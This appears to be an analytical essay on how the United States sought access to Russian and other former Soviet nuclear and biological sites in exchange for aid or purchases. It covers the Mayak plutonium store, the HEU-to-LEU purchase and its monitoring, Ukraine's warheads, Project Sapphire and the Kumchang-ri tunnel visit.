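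After the two rocket projects failed, new management rules required managers to report regularly on cost, schedule and performance, and senior officials to approve each phase of a project before the next could begin. In the defence act for fiscal year 2004, Congress also required on-site managers. GAO interviewed 30 officials for its 2005 review, and 24 said the new system had improved how they carried out projects.

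The review also said that American teams had made 165 trips in 2004, compared with 70 in fiscal year 2001. The number of visits may not have risen, however, because the earlier figure appears to be the one GAO had published in 2001, which covered only the five months to the end of February. At that rate, there would have been about 168 trips in the full year.

Congress, meanwhile, received less detail about the equipment. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997), GAO had welcomed an earlier Pentagon report that listed each item's location, value and delivery date, and commented on the condition of the aid. The Pentagon's February 2005 report to Congress did not describe the equipment's location or condition, according to Government Executive's 2005 news article *GAO*. The Pentagon kept this information in a database that drew on a wider range of sources, and promptly gave GAO access on request.

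In 2001 the Pentagon agreed to assess the efficiency and effectiveness of its projects periodically. By June 2005 it had completed 77 projects but had not done a final evaluation of any of them. GAO recommended a review at the end of every project, and the Pentagon agreed.

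## Where did Russia take the help but refuse the access?

Russia accepted American help but refused much of the access the United States wanted in three areas: a plutonium store at Mayak, the protection of nuclear material in Russia's closed cities, and the laboratories of the old Soviet biological weapons programme. Each area had exceptions, which help to explain the refusals. Some sites may have been too secret to show anyone, and some ministries may have been more obstructive than others. The United States may also have committed its money too early and had little left to bargain with.

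### The plutonium store at Mayak

The START negotiations in 1991 revealed that Russia had too little room to store the plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with enough uranium-235 for use in weapons) that would come out of its dismantled warheads. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998), the Pentagon agreed in October 1992 to spend $15 million on designing a storage facility. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not get construction permits for the first site, at Tomsk-7 in Siberia, so the project moved to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, where work on the foundations began in autumn 1994. That year Russia decided to stand the containers upright instead of laying them flat, which meant redesigning much of the building.

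The two countries were supposed to share the cost equally, and the programme's director did not expect the American half to exceed $275 million. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes a 1996 design for 50,000 containers holding 66 metric tons of plutonium and 536 tons of HEU. The governments funded only one of the two wings, with room for 25,000 containers holding 50 tons of plutonium and perhaps 200 tons of HEU. The estimate for that wing rose to about $500 million, of which the United States was to pay 90%. In 1999 GAO warned that the American share could reach almost $1.3 billion if the Pentagon also paid for the second wing and helped to prepare, package and transport the plutonium.

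The final bill was lower. Rosatom, the Russian agency that runs the store, put the American share at $397.5 million. But the store also took in less plutonium than planned. *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts the amount at 25 tons, half of what the single wing was meant to hold. Russia has pledged not to use this plutonium in weapons.

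### What the Americans wanted to check

The United States asked for access before it committed most of the money. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a working group on making nuclear cuts transparent and irreversible. In May 1995 they agreed to negotiate monitoring of each other's stores of material from dismantled warheads. Russia broke off these wider talks on access late that year, but the United States went ahead with the store anyway. In January 1996 the US defence secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister agreed to build it, and in March the American company Bechtel won the construction contract.

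Hafemeister cites three explanations for the failure from Matthew Bunn, a specialist on nuclear security. Russia had a long tradition of nuclear secrecy, many American officials did not want Russians in American facilities, and the United States never offered Russia a large enough strategic or financial reason to agree. A lot of American money was going to Russia at the time, but it was paying for the building, which Russia could expect to get without agreeing to monitoring.

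At Mayak the Americans wanted to know whether the containers held material that could be used in weapons and whether it had come from dismantled warheads. The origin mattered because Russia had other plutonium. Three of its reactors were still making about a ton a year because nearby towns relied on them for heat and power. If Russia filled the store with plutonium that had never been in a warhead, the United States would have paid for safer storage but would have no evidence that Russia was dismantling warheads.

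The negotiators made progress on monitoring the contents. Under the draft terms, American monitors could visit six times a year and download data from the sensors that tracked each container on its way in. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4% of the total, check the tags on the containers and scan one container from each shaft. Russia would also promise not to remove any material, except in an emergency, without first negotiating a way to assure the United States that the material would not go back into weapons.

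A random sample of 120 containers is a fairly strong check. If a fraction *p* of the containers held something other than what Russia had declared, and a scan always detected this, the chance of finding at least one false container would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^120. That is about 70% if one container in a hundred were false and more than 99% if one in twenty were. These terms came close to verifying the store's contents, but they would not have provided any information about warheads elsewhere.

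Confirming that the plutonium came from warheads was much harder. Russia planned to melt down each pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, and recast it as two-kilogram balls. It also treated the exact mix of plutonium isotopes as secret, and intended to blend plutonium from different sources before anyone measured it. After that, no measurement at the store could show that the plutonium had been in a warhead. The Americans would have had to measure the pits on arrival at the recasting plant and then track the material to Mayak.

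The Pentagon indicated it would provide $650 million to build that plant, more than the estimate for the first wing of the store. Russia turned the money down, and Hafemeister thinks this was probably because it needed to protect classified information. The refusal is some of the best evidence that a lack of money was not the only obstacle.

### How to measure a warhead without revealing its design

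The simplest way to confirm that plutonium comes from a warhead is to watch someone take the warhead apart. In the late 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tried this on American weapons. Its inspectors followed 40 real warheads and 32 fakes through four plants, with cameras, scales and radiation detectors. They had open access, and the agency concluded that such access would reveal classified information. It also thought that redesigned buildings and equipment could protect that information.

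Measuring a warhead from outside can also reveal more than is needed to confirm that it is a warhead. In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector near a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a chart of the energies, called a spectrum, shows which isotopes are present. After 24 minutes, the scientists had a spectrum with signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also showed uranium-232, from which they worked out that the uranium had been in a reactor before Soviet engineers enriched it.

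An information barrier keeps the useful answer and hides the rest. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The two governments agree on the questions. They might ask whether a container holds more than a set mass of plutonium, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons-grade material.
2. They put a detector and a small computer inside a shielded box that cannot send data out.
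3. The host places a closed container next to the box. The detector records the spectrum, and the computer works out the mass and the ratio and compares them with the agreed limits.
4. The box shows a green light if the container passes every test and a red light if it does not. It then erases the data.

If the agreed limit on the ratio were one to ten, an inspector who saw a green light would know that the true ratio was lower. The inspector would not learn whether it was one to fifteen or one to twenty, so the warhead's design would stay hidden.

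Neither side can easily trust the box. The host may worry that it secretly stores data, and the inspector may worry that someone has rigged it to always show green. Both sides can study the design and test the box on plutonium whose composition they already know. The inspector can also ask for several identical boxes, pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart.

The INF Treaty used a simpler version of the same idea. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside the missile's canister, without learning anything important about the warheads' design.

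A green light at Mayak still would not have shown that the plutonium came from weapons. It would have shown that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but plutonium that had never left a production plant could pass the same test. To establish the plutonium's origin, the measurement would have had to take place before Russia recast the pits.

American and Russian laboratories made considerable progress on these techniques during the 1990s. They carried out more than 50 contracts on ways to monitor warhead dismantlement and took gamma-ray measurements of classified objects without revealing classified information. Hafemeister thinks they could have gone further with more political support from both governments.

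### Did Washington give up?

By the early 2000s the United States seemed to have relaxed its demand to confirm where the plutonium came from. In March 2003 GAO reported that the two sides still had not agreed on this, although the Pentagon had committed $349 million and the building was about 90% complete.

By then Russia was also making it harder to finish the job. In May 2002, four months before the planned completion date, it allowed no more than ten Americans working on the project to be in the region at a time. Engineers had to postpone trips, which helped push completion back to December 2003. Russia wanted to protect the material that would go into the store, and the building itself was not especially secret at that stage. GAO staff toured the whole building in July 2002, though on the same trip the atomic energy ministry refused to let them into the nearby Mayak plant.

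Russia began loading the store on 11 July 2006, but it is unclear whether the two governments had settled their dispute by then. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces suggested that they might have agreed on transparency, access and liability, or that the United States might have given up and decided that secure storage mattered more. It noted that *Securing the Bomb 2006*, a report from the Managing the Atom project, still listed the issue as unresolved. The website later added that the June 2006 extension of the umbrella agreement had apparently dealt with liability, but it reported no similar solution for access.

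Loading probably began without a transparency agreement. None of these accounts cites a signed text, and a deal that let Americans check the contents would have given the Pentagon a good answer to critics of the project. Bellona, an environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, called the store's success debatable. The United States got a secure building for a large amount of plutonium, as it originally intended, but probably not the right to check what was inside.

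### Closed buildings in the nuclear cities

The Energy Department helped protect nuclear material that Russia already had in hundreds of buildings. It estimated that Russia held about 600 metric tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and that 243 buildings needed better protection. It first bricked up windows and fitted stronger doors and locks. It then added cameras, motion detectors and computerised accounting where the type and amount of material posed a high proliferation risk. The department wanted to go inside the buildings to see what needed protecting, design the systems, and check that the Russians had installed them properly and were using them.

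GAO counted the results as of January 2003:

| Location | Buildings needing better security | Finished | American access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | 110 | 85 | Generally good |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 133 | 14 | Had or expected at 35, none at 98 |

The totals include central alarm stations, which the Energy Department thought GAO should have left out. Excluding them would lower the number of buildings, but not by enough to explain the contrast.

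Most of the material was in the weapons complex, ten closed cities where Russia made, refurbished and dismantled nuclear weapons. The Energy Department had hoped to start preliminary work in fiscal year 2001 at the four plants that assembled and took apart warheads, but by January 2003 it had not begun at any of them. Access had barely changed since GAO's previous review in February 2001, and Russian officials told GAO that they were very unlikely ever to admit Americans to the most sensitive areas.

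At first the Energy Department sometimes paid anyway. It spent about $1 million on security for a building its staff had never entered, in the closed city of Snezhinsk. It later began enforcing a stricter rule that required access to any building it helped, and an official told GAO that the department would not have approved the Snezhinsk project under that rule.

In September 2001 the Energy Department signed an access agreement with Russia's atomic energy ministry. In April 2002 the department said the agreement would let it start work in several buildings it had been unable to enter. But the agreement covered only who could visit, how often and for how long. It did not open any particular building, and in some cases it reduced access. In July 2002 the ministry used it to keep GAO staff out of the Mayak plant and a civilian fuel factory in Novosibirsk, because their names were not on the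 access list. After reading GAO's draft report, the department said the agreement had been intended only to preserve the access it already had.

The department tried other ways to deal with the lack of access. It could not enter part of one building at Snezhinsk, so it assessed the security there from video and photographs. It also offered to build central stores, so that Russia could move material out of buildings that Americans could not enter. This had worked at Novosibirsk, where one new store replaced nine dilapidated buildings, but by early 2003 nobody had started building one in the weapons complex. Some contracts paid Russian sites to draw up procedures for letting Americans in.

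Because so many buildings stayed closed, the share of the programme's money that the department spent on securing buildings fell from an average of 72% between 1993 and 2000 to 43% in 2001 and 2002. More went on guards, transport and the upkeep of equipment it had already installed. The department cited its growing number of contracts as a sign of progress. GAO was right to be sceptical, because 20 of the 39 contracts signed in 2002 for work at multiple buildings in the weapons complex were worth less than $20,000 each.

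Transport was easier to monitor because Americans could inspect railcars and containers outside the secret sites. In 1999 the Energy Department suspended a project at a civilian site because its staff could not get in. Talks resumed in 2001, and Russia later let the staff in. The suspension may have helped, although civilian sites were generally easier to enter.

Russia and the United States made more progress after GAO's review. In February 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed at Bratislava to speed up nuclear security work. In November 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran these projects for the Energy Department, announced that it had secured weapons-grade material at a facility in Mayak, separate from the Pentagon's store. NNSA (2008) expected to finish the rest of the Bratislava work by the end of that year. But the 2008 deadline covered only the work Russia had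 agreed to, which did not necessarily include every building on the department's original list. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, noted that in February 2007 GAO was still reporting complaints from both departments about access to warhead storage sites where they had finished work.

### Why the navy opened its warhead sites

Russia's navy was much more welcoming. In 1998 it asked the Energy Department to help protect its nuclear warheads, and by early 2003 the department had improved security at 33 of 36 naval sites. Its staff had visited 24 of those 33 sites, some as many as four times. They had not seen the other nine, partly because the Russian defence ministry restricted access and partly because the staff could make only a limited number of trips.

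Many of these places were highly sensitive, including piers where crews loaded nuclear weapons onto submarines. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was dealing with the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looked after stored warheads and was still keeping Americans out of almost all its depots.

American officials offered GAO two possible explanations. The Energy Department sent civilian security experts, whom the navy may have found easier to accept than the military personnel on the Pentagon's teams. Russian law may also have treated storage depots as more sensitive than bases with deployed weapons. If so, secrecy still played a part, but the sites Russia considered most sensitive were not the ones an outsider would consider most dangerous.

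The navy's openness also created a problem for Washington, because better security at a working submarine base might make Russia's nuclear forces more effective. In January 2003 new American guidelines stopped most help to such bases, including some where Russia had already let the Energy Department install fences and guard towers.

### The biological institutes

The Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept a weapons programme that employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. Yeltsin admitted this in 1992 and said the programme was over, but Russia still did not disclose where all the sites were or which pathogens they held.

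Americans first got into many of the institutes through research. In the 1990s the United States, Russia, the European Union and Japan set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work. By 2003 the United States had joint research projects at 49 Russian biological sites, including many that had belonged to the weapons programme. Pentagon officials said they had to build relationships with an institute's managers before the managers would consider help with security.

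Two of the most dangerous pathogen collections were at institutes that gave the Americans access. Vector, in the Novosibirsk region, was one of the world's two declared smallpox repositories. Obolensk, near Moscow, held genetically engineered anthrax. The Pentagon paid for fences, sensors and alarms at both, and began assessing two agricultural centres, Golitsino and Pokrov. By September 2002 it had committed about $14 million to security at the four sites. GAO staff visited all four.

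These visits did not give the Americans a full picture. A Pentagon official told GAO that managers held back information, partly for national security and partly to hide what their institutes had done for the weapons programme. The Pentagon had projects at only 14 of the 49 sites, and relied on other US agencies to tell it about security problems at the rest. Its work at Vector and Obolensk also did little to prevent theft of samples by staff, which many experts considered the greater danger. At one former weapons site, a lock and a piece of string pressed into wax secured a room containing dangerous pathogens.

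Other institutes stayed closed to Americans. The defence ministry kept them out of four laboratories with large pathogen collections. Civilian ministries also refused access, the health ministry to its five anti-plague institutes and a network of field stations, and the agriculture ministry to a major animal disease institute. Pentagon officials thought the health ministry feared that taking part in the programme would amount to admitting that the anti-plague institutes had worked on biological weapons.

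Bureaucracy made matters worse, because nine Russian ministries and other organisations controlled the biological sites and the Pentagon had no single partner with which to negotiate an implementing agreement. In 1999 the Russian government rejected a draft agreement between the Pentagon and the health ministry, saying that one ministry should not make an exclusive deal. It also rejected a version that the US health department would have signed instead of the Pentagon. The Pentagon had reached implementing agreements in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, but in Russia it had to send its projects through the science centre in Moscow, whose purchasing system was not designed for large construction contracts.

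One defence ministry laboratory, a former weapons facility called Kirov-200, began to open in August 2002, when Senator Lugar helped to start talks with its managers about joint research. By early 2003 the Russian government had nearly finished transferring the laboratory to the education ministry, and Pentagon officials expected the change to make security projects possible. The transfer suggests that access depended partly on which ministry was in charge, but Russia may have been willing to give up the laboratory because it no longer did secret military work there.

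### Secrecy, ministries or early money?

The four sets of sites compare as follows, using GAO's figures from late 2002 and early 2003.

| Sites | US money committed | When the US sought access | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak store | $349 million | Before and during construction | Visits to the unfinished building, but no agreement on origin |
| Nuclear weapons complex | Part of $835 million for all nuclear material sites | Sometimes after paying, later as a condition | Access, or the prospect of it, at 35 of 133 buildings |
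| Naval warhead sites | $159 million | After the navy asked for help | Visits to 24 of the 33 sites improved |
| Biological institutes | $14 million for security | Before starting security work | Work at two sites and assessments at two more, with at least ten institutes closed |

Secrecy best explains the broad pattern. Within the Energy Department's programme, Russia opened fuel stores far more readily than weapons plants, although the money, the American agency and often the Russian ministry were the same. Dangerous sites were not always secret, however. Russia let Americans into the nerve agent depots at Kizner and Shchuch'ye. Pentagon officials thought this was because Russia had already declared its chemical weapons and international inspectors were visiting regularly. American visitors would learn little new there. At an anti-plague institute, by contrast, the first visit could have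 exposed something Russia had never admitted.

Access also depended on which ministry was in charge, most clearly where the navy and the 12th Main Directorate treated similar weapons so differently. Civilian bodies were not always more open than military ones. The navy let Americans onto its submarine piers, while the health ministry would not let them into a plague institute. Officials who wanted the help for their own sites seem to have been more willing to grant access in return.

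Committing money early probably weakened the American position at Mayak, because abandoning a nearly finished building would have embarrassed the Pentagon. But early commitments do not explain most of the other refusals. The Pentagon had spent nothing on security at the closed biological institutes. In the weapons complex, 98 buildings stayed closed even though the Energy Department made access a condition for new work.

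Withholding the money kept the United States from paying for work it could not see, but it also left the material in those buildings behind older locks and fences. The United States wanted that material secured at least as much as Russia did, so Russian officials could refuse a visit and reasonably expect another American offer.

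## When did a purchase or a direct trade secure access?

In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads into fuel for power stations and sell the fuel to the United States. American monitors followed much of the work inside four plants in Russia's closed cities. One of the plants was at Mayak, where the same atomic energy ministry was resisting American plans to monitor the plutonium store.

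In three smaller deals, the host country also received a stated return for a specific concession. Ukraine handed over its warheads, Kazakhstan gave up a stock of uranium, and North Korea let Americans into a tunnel.

### How warheads became reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use low-enriched uranium (LEU) with 4–5%, and the uranium in Russian weapons had about 90%. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed diluting surplus Soviet weapons uranium and selling it as fuel.

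The two governments negotiated the purchase in the same talks that set up CTR in Russia. Their six-page agreement called for Russia to dilute 10 tons of weapons uranium a year for five years and then 30 tons a year until it reached 500 tons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia insisted on doing the work at home because the uranium's isotopic composition was secret. Doing so also gave its underfunded nuclear plants work.

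GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) sets out the process:

1. Plants at Mayak and Seversk received uranium parts from the sites that dismantled warheads, and cut them into metal chips.
2. They heated the chips to turn them into an oxide, then removed impurities.
3. Seversk and a plant at Zelenogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk, turned the oxide into a gas, uranium hexafluoride.
4. Those two plants and a third, at Novouralsk in the Urals, mixed the gas with slightly enriched uranium called blendstock.
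5. They loaded the resulting LEU into cylinders and sent it by rail to St Petersburg, where ships took it to the United States.

In a typical year Russia mixed 30 tons of weapons uranium enriched to 90% with 885 tons of blendstock enriched to 1.5%. This gave 915 tons of fuel with a uranium-235 content of (30 × 0.90 + 885 × 0.015) / 915, or about 4.4%.

Russia made the blendstock, the material used to dilute the weapons uranium, by enriching the leftovers from decades of Soviet production. Natural uranium would have been simpler to use, but it would have left too much of two unwanted isotopes in the fuel. According to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), an account by a State Department adviser, a year's blendstock took about 4 million separative work units (SWU, the industry's measure of enrichment effort) to make, and the finished fuel represented 5.5 million. Diluting weapons uranium was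 an inefficient way to make fuel, and made sense only as a way to get rid of it.

### Paying for each delivery

A government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), bought the fuel from Tenex, a Russian company controlled by the atomic energy ministry. The first price was $82.10 per separative work unit (SWU). USEC resold the fuel to American power companies, so customers paid for most of the programme and Congress did not have to approve funding each year.

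USEC paid Russia promptly for the enrichment, which made up about two-thirds of the fuel's value. The other third was the value of the natural uranium needed to make the same fuel from scratch. American power companies normally supplied their own natural uranium and paid USEC only to enrich it. When USEC gave them Russian fuel instead, their natural uranium piled up unused. Russia was owed the value of that uranium but could not sell it in the United States, because American producers had won trade restrictions against cheap Soviet uranium.

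In August 1998 Russia suspended deliveries, partly over this dispute. They resumed after a settlement in March 1999. Under the settlement, the US Energy Department bought two years' worth of the natural uranium for $325 million, and Russia gained the right to sell or take back the rest. Russia stopped shipping again in May 2000, when a Swiss trading company tried to seize Russia's American earnings to collect a debt. President Clinton issued an order protecting the money, and deliveries resumed.

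These interruptions show that paying on delivery gave both sides a way to object. Russia could hold back the next shipment, and the United States could refuse one. In 1997 American monitors found that a cylinder did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the State Department rejected it. USEC bought it two years later under a separate commercial contract. Neither side lost much by stopping for a while. If the deal had collapsed halfway, the weapons uranium already bought would still have been out of Russia's stockpile, whereas a half-built plutonium store would have been useless.

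Money from the purchase also went to people who could grant access. Russia's atomic energy ministry ran the plants, negotiated the monitoring and controlled the company that sold the fuel, whereas CTR payments often went to American contractors. In *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* (2013), Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, contrast the purchase, a "mutually advantageous commercial deal", with Nunn–Lugar, in which America was the donor and Russia the recipient. They estimate that the purchase earned Russia as much as $17 billion, of which about $13 billion went to the treasury. In 1999 the purchase provided almost 3% of the federal government's revenue.

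That year a nationalist committee chairman in the Russian parliament called a hearing on whether to withdraw from the deal. Critics said Russia was selling the uranium for a tenth of its worth and weakening its defences. Rybachenkov, who represented the foreign ministry at the hearing, replied that the nuclear industry needed the money and that Russia would still have an estimated 700 tons of HEU. The parliament rejected withdrawal.

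### What did the $100 million advance buy?

The purchase did not automatically secure access. The first low-enriched uranium (LEU) arrived in 1995, but American monitors did not visit a Russian plant until February 1996. About a third of the LEU delivered by the end of 1998 left Russia unmonitored. The State and Energy Departments told GAO that this was deliberate, because they wanted to get weapons uranium out of Russia while they were still negotiating the details.

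In October 1996 the ministry agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a $100 million advance, which USEC paid that December. USEC deducted the advance from what it owed for later deliveries, so Russia was paid sooner but received no extra money. Early payment was valuable to a ministry short of cash, and it cost the United States little as long as the deliveries continued. The Energy Department reported that Russia had put 95% of the promised measures into effect by February 1998.

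Monitors could visit each plant up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. They checked documents, put seals on containers and measured the uranium with portable detectors. At first Russian technicians had to operate the detectors while the Americans watched, because the Americans were not certified to work in Russian plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), which helped run the programme, says monitors took between 2,500 and 3,000 measurements a year.

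The United States also opened a permanent office in Novouralsk in August 1996. Two to four monitors usually staffed it in two-month shifts and could enter the plant every day. Unlike CTR auditors, they did not have to give a month's notice, so the plant had less opportunity to prepare for them.

The strongest measure was equipment that continuously monitored the mixing. According to Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, detectors on the outside of three pipes measured the weapons uranium and blendstock going in and the low-enriched uranium coming out. The equipment calculated enrichment from the intensity of uranium-235's gamma rays and the density of the gas.

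To measure the flow, a neutron source split some of the passing uranium-235 atoms. A shutter opened and closed every ten seconds, which produced pulses of radioactive fragments. Detectors further down the pipe timed the arrival of the pulses, which gave the speed of the gas. The shutter on the weapons uranium pipe also stayed closed during every other ten-minute period. If the same pattern appeared in the LEU pipe, uranium from the first pipe was flowing into the fuel.

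This was much better than occasional samples. Between February 1996 and October 1998 the monitors at Novouralsk had obtained only 11 samples from the mixing point. The equipment was still not precise enough for exact accounting, because its specification allowed a 20% error in measuring the uranium flowing through the pipes.

Even with the advance, Russia was slow to install the equipment. Russian officials wanted to license it first and worried about how Americans would use the data. The first set went into Novouralsk in early 1999, two years late. A ministry official had told GAO that this was a pilot test and that there were no plans for the other plants. Yet the 1996 agreement gave the United States the right to install the equipment at Zelenogorsk and at any future mixing plant. Zelenogorsk received it in 2003 and Seversk in October 2004, nearly eight years after the advance. By then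 Russia had diluted more than 200 tons.

The United States might have got the equipment sooner by releasing the $100 million in instalments, one for each plant. But most of the other measures took effect within about a year. The ministry also needed cash in 1996, so a smaller first payment might not have persuaded it.

### Did the uranium come from warheads?

Monitoring mattered because Russia had a commercial reason to cheat. American trade restrictions kept out ordinary Russian low-enriched uranium but made an exception for fuel made from warhead uranium. Without monitors, Russia could have sold newly enriched fuel under the exception and kept its weapons uranium.

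By 1999 American officials were confident that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but not yet highly confident that all the fuel came from it. Continuous monitoring at all three mixing plants largely resolved that doubt, but it could not show that the uranium had ever been in a warhead.

Americans had no access to the four Russian plants that took warheads apart. At Mayak and Seversk they could see sealed containers that had held weapons parts, and metal chips after the parts had been cut up, but in 1999 they were still negotiating to watch the cutting. The shapes of the parts were secret, so the Energy Department suggested covering them with shrouds. Mayak was interested in a demonstration, but the Russian ministry had not approved it. Russia may have allowed monitors to watch later, since Timbie lists the cutting among the operations they observed. Even so, a monitor who watched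 a shrouded piece of uranium being cut up would not have seen it come out of a warhead.

Hafemeister writes that spot checks gave confidence that the uranium came from warheads, but the public GAO report he cites does not support this. GAO discussed the question only in a classified version of the report. In the public version, it said that monitors could not follow the uranium through the entire process.

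This gap mattered less than it did for plutonium in the Mayak store, because diluted uranium was no longer usable in weapons, wherever it had come from. But Russia also had HEU outside its warheads, including fuel for research and naval reactors, so the purchase could not prove how many warheads Russia had dismantled. The purchase also left the rest of the stockpile unmonitored. According to *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper on the American office in Novouralsk, negotiators designed the agreement to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties.

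In March 1998 the US energy secretary asked for more access, including to the dismantlement of warheads. Russian ministry officials replied that this belonged in other arms control negotiations. Energy Department officials acknowledged that such access would be difficult to get without a treaty that let both countries verify each other's cuts. A purchase worth billions had opened plants that processed weapons uranium, but Russia kept the places where it handled complete warheads closed to the United States, as it did under the aid program.

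### What could Russia inspect?

Russia could check that the United States used the LEU for fuel and did not enrich it again for weapons. Its monitors had the right to visit USEC's plant in Ohio, later one in Kentucky, and the five factories that made the fuel, but not the power stations. In October 2005 seven Russians spent two weeks visiting the Kentucky plant and two of the factories.

Russia used these rights much less often. GAO counted seven Russian visits from 1996 to 1998, while Benton and colleagues describe the October 2005 visit as the fifth, so the two sources probably counted differently. By then, American teams were making up to 24 trips a year.

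The United States gave up little by admitting the Russians, since the sites were commercial and the country no longer needed new weapons uranium. Reciprocity probably helped Russian officials defend the arrangement at home, because they could describe it as mutual monitoring. It is harder to argue that the visits themselves persuaded Russia to open its plants, because the ministry accepted stronger measures in 1996 in return for money.

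The arrangement ended on schedule in December 2013, after Russia had diluted all 500 tons. Some Americans wanted an extension, but Russian officials said their own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus. By January 2013 Tenex also had about $6 billion in contracts to sell fuel directly to American power companies, so it could earn money in the United States without giving up weapons uranium or admitting monitors.

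### Ukraine's price for its warheads

Ukraine could not use the strategic warheads on its territory, but it could delay their removal. In 1992 it let Russia take the tactical weapons, and later complained that it had received nothing for the uranium in them. It then asked for security guarantees, help dismantling missiles and payment for the nuclear material in the remaining warheads. In November 1993 its parliament approved START but claimed ownership of the weapons and said the treaty covered only 42% of the warheads.

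The uranium purchase gave the US government a way to pay. The government refused to let USEC sign the fuel contract with Tenex until Russia, Ukraine and the United States had settled what would happen to the warheads. The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994, and the companies signed their contract the same day.

Ukraine agreed to send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia agreed to send fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to pay for the fuel and recovered the money from later LEU deliveries. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn–Lugar aid.

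The first stage of the exchange required Ukraine to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia to supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Each side could therefore see whether the other was keeping its commitments before most of the warheads had moved. The last warheads left Ukraine on 1 June 1996.

The security terms could not work this way. Ukraine wanted guarantees but received assurances, which the United States, Britain and Russia signed in Budapest in December 1994. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had delivered everything it promised long before, so it had no warheads to hold back in response.

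Timbie considers the fuel compensation crucial to the agreement, along with the assurances and the aid. He also says that making the uranium purchase depend on settling other disputes was inherently risky, even though it worked. If the talks with Ukraine had failed, Washington would have had to choose between dropping its demand and giving up the purchase.

### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan's uranium was a simpler case because the country wanted to get rid of it. About 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, made for Soviet submarine fuel, lay in a poorly secured warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant near Ust-Kamenogorsk. Russia did not want it back. Early in 1994 Kazakhstan let an American specialist take samples, which confirmed that the uranium was about 90% uranium-235.

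Thirty-one Americans flew in secretly that October to pack it. They worked 12 hours a day for four weeks and moved the material from 1,032 containers into 448 shipping containers. Three large military transport aircraft then carried it to the United States, and the Clinton administration announced the operation on 23 November. Kazakhstan received compensation worth about $30 million, including medical equipment, computers and vehicles.

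The team had to enter the warehouse to remove the uranium, so Kazakhstan did not need to agree to a separate inspection regime. Once the uranium was gone, there was nothing left to monitor. Kazakhstan had already renounced nuclear weapons and wanted Western investment in its oil industry, so the $30 million was probably not its main reason for agreeing.

### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In North Korea, the United States obtained a visit instead of material. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998, the American press reported that intelligence agencies suspected a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea denied this and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site.

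The United States and North Korea reached a deal in New York on 16 March 1999. North Korea agreed to invite an American team in May and allow further visits later, and the United States agreed to take a step to improve political and economic relations. Around the same time, the United States promised 100,000 tons of food linked to a potato-growing project, and then several hundred thousand tons more through the World Food Programme.

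American officials said that the food was humanitarian aid and that they had not paid for the visit. North Korea treated the food as payment for the visit. The timing supports the North Korean account, although the country was suffering from famine and the United States had sent food before. Because the aid was officially separate from the visit, Washington could deny that it had given in to the $300 million demand.

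The team found a large, unfinished and empty network of tunnels. The State Department reported in June 1999 that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and was not well suited to either. A second visit in May 2000 showed no significant change.

The inspection resolved the question about the tunnel better than satellite pictures could have, but it provided no assurance about other sites. North Korea also had nine months after the first reports to remove equipment, though the shape and size of the tunnels would have been harder to disguise.

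### What did these deals have that aid lacked?

| Deal | What the host provided | What it received | Could Americans measure it? | Reciprocal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian uranium | LEU from 500 tons of HEU | Up to $17 billion | Yes, at the plants and on delivery | Yes |
| Ukrainian warheads | About 1,900 warheads, sent to Russia | Fuel, aid and assurances | Less directly, as Russia took them | No |
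| Project Sapphire | About 600 kg of HEU | About $30 million in compensation | Yes | No |
| Kumchang-ri | Visits to one site | Food aid, though Washington denied a link | No material, but they could inspect the tunnels | No |

Each of these deals had a clear point at which both sides could tell whether they had got what they wanted. That point came when a cylinder of LEU arrived, a warhead left Ukraine, or an American walked through the tunnel. Reciprocity was not essential, since only the Russian purchase had it. Payment for results was not unique to these deals, since CTR contractors were also paid only after an American official accepted their work. But at Mayak the Pentagon could accept a finished building and still lack the information it wanted about the plutonium.

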